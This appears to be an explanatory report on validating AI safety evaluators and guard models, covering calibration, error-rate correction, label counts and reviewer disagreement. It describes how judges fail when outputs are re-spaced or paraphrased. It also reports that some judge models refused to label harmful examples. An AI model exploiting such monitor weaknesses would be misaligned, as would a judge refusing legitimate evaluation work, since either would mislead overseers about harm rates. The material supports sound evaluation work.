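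With UniGuard, Pham and colleagues tried to make one small model work across interfaces. They took 1,000 cases from public safety datasets and had a language model rewrite each one as a conversation, as logs of a single agent and as logs of several agents working together. A user's plan to obtain private data might be a direct request in one version and a tool call in another. They then trained the small Qwen3Guard model further on these rewrites and the original prompts and replies, 8,482 examples in total.

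Training combined three aims:

total loss = classification loss + 0.3 × contrastive loss + calibration loss

The classification loss penalises wrong labels. The contrastive loss trains the model to represent versions of the same case similarly if they share a label, and to keep different cases apart. The calibration loss compares the model's confidence in its label for one version with the average probability it gives the correct label on the others. If the model is 95% confident about an agent log but gives the correct label an average probability of only 60% on the other versions, the loss penalises it for overconfidence. The loss also penalises underconfidence, with half the weight.

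UniGuard scored 57 points higher than the model it started from on ATBench, 61 higher on PolicyGuardBench and 18 higher on DynaBench, while losing only 0.35 points on average on ordinary prompts and replies. Showing the model several versions of each case was much less effective without the contrastive loss, which linked those versions during training. Without that loss, the model scored 42.6 on ATBench and 37.6 on PolicyGuardBench.

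The gain on ATBench may be less impressive than it looks. If half of the logs are unsafe, flagging all of them would score 66.7, slightly more than UniGuard's 66.4. Versions of UniGuard with 4 and 8 billion parameters scored 67.1 and 66.8, about the same as flagging everything. Separate false positive and false negative rates would show whether UniGuard distinguishes safe logs from unsafe ones any better than that. The DynaBench score of 74.9 is better evidence because it is 9 points above the score for flagging everything. Pham and colleagues caution that their training logs are synthetic, and they don't claim that UniGuard can handle new tools or new kinds of harm.

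The calibration training affected staffing more than F1. Companies often let a guard model decide the cases it is confident about and have people review the rest. Pham and colleagues chose a confidence threshold at which the model would decide at least 80% of cases in their development data, leaving at most 200 in every 1,000 for people to review. On ATBench, with the threshold chosen in the same way, the version without calibration training left 659 in every 1,000 for review, and the full version left 267. The uncalibrated version was more accurate on the cases it did decide, with an F1 of 87.5 against 75.0, but a company using it would need more than three times as many reviewers as planned.

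## How much new validation a reused evaluator needs

Few companies are likely to train a guard model like UniGuard themselves, and many will use an evaluator that somebody else built, such as the safety evaluators in Microsoft's Foundry, which customers can run on their own applications. Microsoft can't check its evaluators on every customer's product, so each customer has to work out how well Microsoft's checks apply to its own product.

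### What Microsoft checked

For each kind of harm, people and the evaluator both scored the 500 English texts mentioned earlier, 250 images generated from written prompts, and 250 texts generated from prompts that included images. Microsoft then counted how often the two scores matched exactly, came within one level of each other, and came within two. Agreement was lower for violence and hate than for the other two harms by all three measures, but Microsoft doesn't publish the match rates.

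As with the groundedness scores earlier, a match within two levels is weak evidence, because two people picking scores at random on this scale would match this closely 53% of the time. Such a match can also hide the disagreements that matter most to a customer. The service normally passes a 3 and fails a 5, so if the evaluator gives a summary a 3 and a reviewer gives it a 5, the scores count as a match even though only the reviewer found a defect.

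The human and automated guidelines had diverged most for hate and unfairness, so a low match rate there could mean that the evaluator makes mistakes or that it correctly applies different guidelines. Microsoft could find out which by asking people to relabel some of the texts under the evaluator's guidelines. If the new labels matched the evaluator's much more often, the difference in guidelines would be the main cause of the low match rate.

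Besides gaps in languages and longer conversations, Microsoft lists gaps in its hate evaluations, which cover some groups defined by gender, race, ethnicity or nationality but none defined by disability, sexuality or religion. A travel service for disabled people would therefore learn little from a low defect rate for hate. Customers also don't get the evaluators' false positive and false negative rates, which they would need to correct a measured defect rate.

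### Correcting a measured rate

Suppose an evaluator catches 90% of harmful outputs (its detection rate) and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones. A company checks it on adversarial chatbot conversations, where 20% of replies are harmful, and then uses it on ordinary email summaries, where 1% are harmful.

| | Chatbot | Email summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Harmful | 2,000 | 100 |
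| Harmful outputs flagged | 1,800 | 90 |
| Harmless outputs flagged | 400 | 495 |
| Flagged rate | 22% | 5.85% |
| Precision | 82% | 15% |

To correct the flagged rate, the company can rearrange the formula for measured rates from the section on Microsoft's framework:

true rate = (flagged rate − false positive rate) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

For the summaries, that is (5.85% − 5%) / (90% − 5%), or 1%.

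Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it is well known in medical testing. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) apply it to LLM judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. They tested it on human votes for the better of two chatbot answers, with GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The judge's raw win rates were biased for all six chatbots, and the correction removed most of the bias. But the average 95% confidence intervals were 18 to 27 percentage points wide. Such intervals may be tolerable for a win rate near 50%, but they are too wide to be useful for a harm rate near 1%.

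Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when harm becomes rarer, provided the evaluator's two error rates stay the same. Some simpler corrections, such as subtracting a fixed number of points, don't work. In the chatbot test, the evaluator's rate was 2 points too high (22% instead of 20%). If the company subtracted 2 points from the summariser's 5.85%, it would report 3.85%, almost four times the true rate.

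The error rates will often change, as the earlier sections on new models, languages and interfaces showed. Suppose the evaluator wrongly flags 8% of harmless summaries, perhaps because many of the emails quote angry customers. It will then flag 8.82% of all summaries. If the company still uses the old 5% in its correction, it will calculate (8.82% − 5%) / 85% and report that 4.5% of summaries are harmful, when the true rate is 1%. This error is hard to notice because 4.5% looks plausible. If the false positive rate had instead fallen to 3%, the error would be easier to notice, because the formula would give an impossible harm rate of −1.3%.

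A weak evaluator makes this worse. The correction divides by the gap between the detection rate and the false positive rate, so a small gap magnifies any mistake. A 3-point mistake in the false positive rate adds about 3.5 points to the corrected harm rate when the gap is 85 points, and about 10 points when the gap is 30.

Statisticians call this gap Youden's J. A perfect judge has a J of 1, and one that guesses has a J of 0. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured J for two judges that marked two models' answers to exam questions:

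| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma 3 12B's answers | J on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Maths | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

Both judges were far better at marking Qwen's biology answers than Gemma's. When Fiedler corrected the two models' biology scores with one shared set of error rates, a comparison ranked the weaker model higher with high confidence. In his simulations, a shared correction could also be worse than no correction. Marking exam answers is a different task from spotting harm, but the same arithmetic applies to correcting a harm evaluator's scores.

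Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. The company shouldn't share them if the two values clearly differ, but sharing may be unsafe even if the values look alike. For example, an evaluator that catches 93% of harmful summaries and wrongly flags 8% of harmless ones has a J of 0.85, the same as on the chatbot, but the old correction would give a harm rate of 4.5% when the true rate is 1%. Comparing each of the two error rates separately across the models is safer.

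Either check requires human labels from the new product, which the company hoped to avoid paying for. Fiedler acknowledges that this cancels part of the saving, although once a judge has proved stable on a set of models, later evaluations of those models can reuse its error rates.

### How many labels are enough

Beyer and colleagues suggest that anyone introducing a new attack or defence should check by hand, for instance on 100 examples, that the judge still works. A check of that size will catch a big failure. If the false positive rate had risen from 5% to 25%, reviewers would find about 25 errors in 100 harmless outputs, with a 95% interval of 17% to 35%.

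The same check can't reliably measure small differences. The table below uses the exact method that Beyer and colleagues recommend to calculate intervals for a case where reviewers find that the evaluator wrongly flags 5% of the harmless summaries they read. The last column gives the corrected harm rates that each interval implies if the evaluator flags 5.85% of all summaries and catches exactly 90% of the harmful ones.

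| Harmless summaries checked | Wrongly flagged | False positive rate, 95% interval | Corrected harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% | 0% to 4.8% |
| 400 | 20 | 3.1% to 7.6% | 0% to 3.2% |
| 1,000 | 50 | 3.7% to 6.5% | 0% to 2.5% |

For telling a false positive rate of 5% from one of 8%, 100 labels are too few and 400 are barely enough. Even with 1,000, the company can't tell whether the summariser's harm rate is close to zero or above 2%. If it instead skipped the evaluator and had people label 1,000 randomly chosen summaries, and they found 10 harmful ones, the interval for the harm rate would be 0.5% to 1.8%.

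By Lee and colleagues' formula, correcting this evaluator's results works better than counting the same number of human labels only if more than about 8% of outputs are harmful. None of the seven real judges they examined was accurate enough to beat human labels alone on the chatbot votes, though GPT-4.1-mini was on another benchmark.

A company can also combine the two. A method called PPI++, which Fiedler tested, starts from the human labels and uses the evaluator to adjust them:

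estimate = harm rate by human labels + λ × (flagged rate on all outputs − flagged rate on the labelled ones)

Suppose people find that 1% of 1,000 random summaries are harmful. The evaluator flags 5% of those 1,000 but 5.85% of all summaries, so the sample probably has a slightly smaller share of harmful summaries than the full set. With λ set to 0.15, roughly the best value in this example, the estimate rises to 1.13%. With λ at 0, the evaluator has no effect. This method doesn't depend on old error rates because it uses labels from the product being measured. In Fiedler's simulations, it stayed fairly reliable even when the judge was much better on one model than on the other.

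The number of labels the evaluator saves depends mostly on how common the harm is. In this example, the evaluator makes 1,000 human labels about as informative as 3,000 if 20% of outputs are harmful, but only about as informative as 1,150 if 1% are. So reusing an evaluator saves the most labelling on adversarial tests, where harm is common, and very little when the company is measuring how often ordinary users encounter harm.

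Missed harm is even harder to measure. About one summary in 100 is harmful, so the company would have to label around 10,000 random summaries to find 100 harmful ones. If people instead read 300 of the summaries that the evaluator cleared and find nothing harmful, the company can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of cleared summaries are harmful. But 1% of the 9,415 cleared summaries is 94, so the evaluator could still have missed more harmful summaries than the 90 it caught. The company could provoke harmful summaries with adversarial emails, but this would only measure the detection rate for adversarial emails, and everyday failures may be harder to detect.

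### When reviewers make mistakes or disagree

All these calculations treat human labels as correct. When harm is rare, even a few human mistakes can make a good evaluator look bad. Suppose 10 of 1,000 summaries are harmful. A reviewer recognises all 10 but also mislabels 1% of the harmless ones, so she marks about 20 as harmful. The evaluator flags 9 of the 10 harmful summaries and probably none or one of those she mislabelled. It therefore appears to catch about half of the harmful summaries, though it catches 90%. A second reviewer could correct most of these mistakes by rereading only the 20 or so summaries that the first one marked.

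Sometimes two reviewers disagree and neither is wrong. "Dave says the new rota is insane" could be an insult to people with mental illness or ordinary slang. A careful reviewer could defend either label, but reviewers usually have to pick one. If they tend to label such sentences harmless and the judge tends to flag them, the judge will seem inaccurate, even though it and the reviewers might agree that both labels are reasonable.

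*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of choosing the best judge from 9 commercial language models across 11 rating tasks. One used ratings where people had to pick a single label, and the other used ratings that included every label a person considered reasonable. Judges chosen using the single-label ratings performed up to 31% worse.

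Disputed cases also change the defect rate. Suppose 30 of 1,000 summaries are clearly demeaning and another 50 are ambiguous. Five reviewers label each summary, and on each ambiguous one, four of the five choose "harmless".

| What the company counts as a defect | Defect rate |
|---|---|
| Summaries that most reviewers label demeaning | 3% |
| The average share of reviewers who choose "demeaning" | 4% |
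| Summaries that reviewers could reasonably call demeaning | 8% |

If a judge flags all 80 summaries, 50 of those flags are false positives under the first rule and none are under the last. The company has to choose a rule before anyone can say how accurate the judge is, and a children's tutor might need a stricter rule than a fiction assistant.

Collecting more ratings per item and offering better response options both make validation more reliable. In an earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan and colleagues simulated raters with different opinions. A decision based on one rating differed from the whole group's decision for 30% of items. Collecting three ratings per item instead of one improved the choice of judge more than anything else they varied. But one rating worked as well as three when the response options covered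 ambiguous cases, for instance with a "maybe" that raters had to choose if both "yes" and "no" seemed reasonable. Real outputs may be less ambiguous than the simulated ones, but adding a "maybe" takes almost no effort.

### Tests that need fewer human labels

A company can find some faults in a judge before paying for many new labels. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026), at RAND, built the *Judge Reliability Harness*, an open-source tool that alters outputs in ways that should affect the label predictably. It rewrites a harmful reply as a harmless one, or the reverse, and checks whether the judge changes its label. It also paraphrases replies, changes their length, and adds blank lines or spaces, none of which should affect the label. For agents, it edits the record of a task so that the agent breaks a rule or no longer breaks one.

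Dev and colleagues tested four judges and found none reliable on every benchmark. On HarmBench, the judges gave the expected label for 77% of lengthened replies and 72% of paraphrases, but for only 50% to 62% of replies with altered spacing. On FORTRESS, a benchmark about national security and public safety, they did better with altered spacing (73% to 83%) but detected only half of the reversed labels. So a company can't assume that a judge that passes these tests on one product's outputs will pass them on another's.

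The numbers are rough, though. Dev and colleagues used only 10 original items from each of these benchmarks. On HarmBench, the judges averaged 68% even on exact copies of the original replies, so spacing explains only part of their low scores. In the agent tests, Claude Opus 4.5 missed 5 of 16 violations and GPT-4o missed 2, a gap that could easily be due to chance. The agent tests also took more human work than the others, because people had to edit 14 of the 16 records in which the tool had tried to introduce a violation.

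Failing these tests is a good reason to fix or replace a judge, but passing them is weak evidence that it is accurate. A judge that always applies the chatbot's policy to email summaries could give the same verdict however a summary is spaced or paraphrased, and still get the defect rate wrong.

If the company has to replace its judge, it can draw on *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems of Large Language Models* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026), which tested 37 general language models as judges with five styles of prompt, narrowing the field in stages. The best combination, GPT-4o with a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning, had an F1 score of 0.96 on 534 examples. Models with at least 32 billion parameters usually did best with more complex prompts, while most smaller ones did better with simpler prompts. A company that changes the model but keeps the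 old prompt may therefore get worse results than it could with a prompt suited to the new model.

The score of 0.96 comes from a set in which about half of the examples were positive, and one person labeled them all. On a product where 1% of outputs are harmful, a judge with that score could be wrong about four of every five outputs it flags.

Some judges also failed to return a verdict. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini because content filters blocked the harmful examples. Llama 3.3 sometimes refused to judge them. Missing verdicts can make a product look safer than it is. If 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful and a filter stops the judge from reading 50 of those, even a perfect judge will find only 50 harmful replies among the remaining 950 and report a rate of 5.3% instead of 10%. People should label any replies that don't get a verdict from the judge.

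### What to recheck after each change

How much a company has to redo depends on what has changed:

| What changed | What the company can keep | What it should recheck |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | Old outputs and their human labels | Both error rates, the prompt, and outputs that the new judge won't label |
| Policy | Old outputs, and human labels that the new rules don't affect | Human labels for outputs that the new rules do affect, then both error rates |
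| Model | Policy, annotation guidelines and test inputs | Both error rates on newly labelled outputs, especially if the writing style has changed |
| Language or medium | Broad harm definitions | Guidelines, agreement between reviewers, whether the judge receives everything it needs, and both error rates |

A new judge takes the least work to check, because the company can run it on outputs that people have already labelled. Fiedler notes that practical guides already recommend this. A new policy requires some relabelling but no new outputs. A new model requires new outputs and new labels, and a new language or medium may also require different reviewers.

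The email summariser combines several of these changes, since it has a new policy and produces a new kind of text. The company could validate its old evaluator in this order:

1. Two reviewers independently label the same 50 summaries, including some difficult ones. If they often disagree, the company rewrites the guidelines before doing anything else.
2. The company changes the spacing and wording of some summaries and reverses the meaning of others, to see whether the evaluator responds as it should.
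3. Reviewers label 100 ordinary summaries and 100 produced from adversarial emails. If the evaluator does much worse than it did on the chatbot, the company changes its instructions or threshold and tests it on fresh examples.
4. If the release decision depends on the harm rate in ordinary use, reviewers label 1,000 random summaries. Ten harmful ones would be just enough to show that the rate is below a limit of 2%.

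That adds up to 1,300 labels, which would take about 22 hours at one minute each. A company needs the fourth step to publish a harm rate for ordinary use. If it only wants to know whether a new filter has reduced harm on the same adversarial emails, it could stop after the third step, provided the improvement is large.

The summariser team should save the outputs, the human labels, and the exact versions of the policy, prompt and judge. If the next team has only the final agreement figure, it can't test a new judge on the old labels or work out which labels a policy change affects, so it will have to collect all the labels again.
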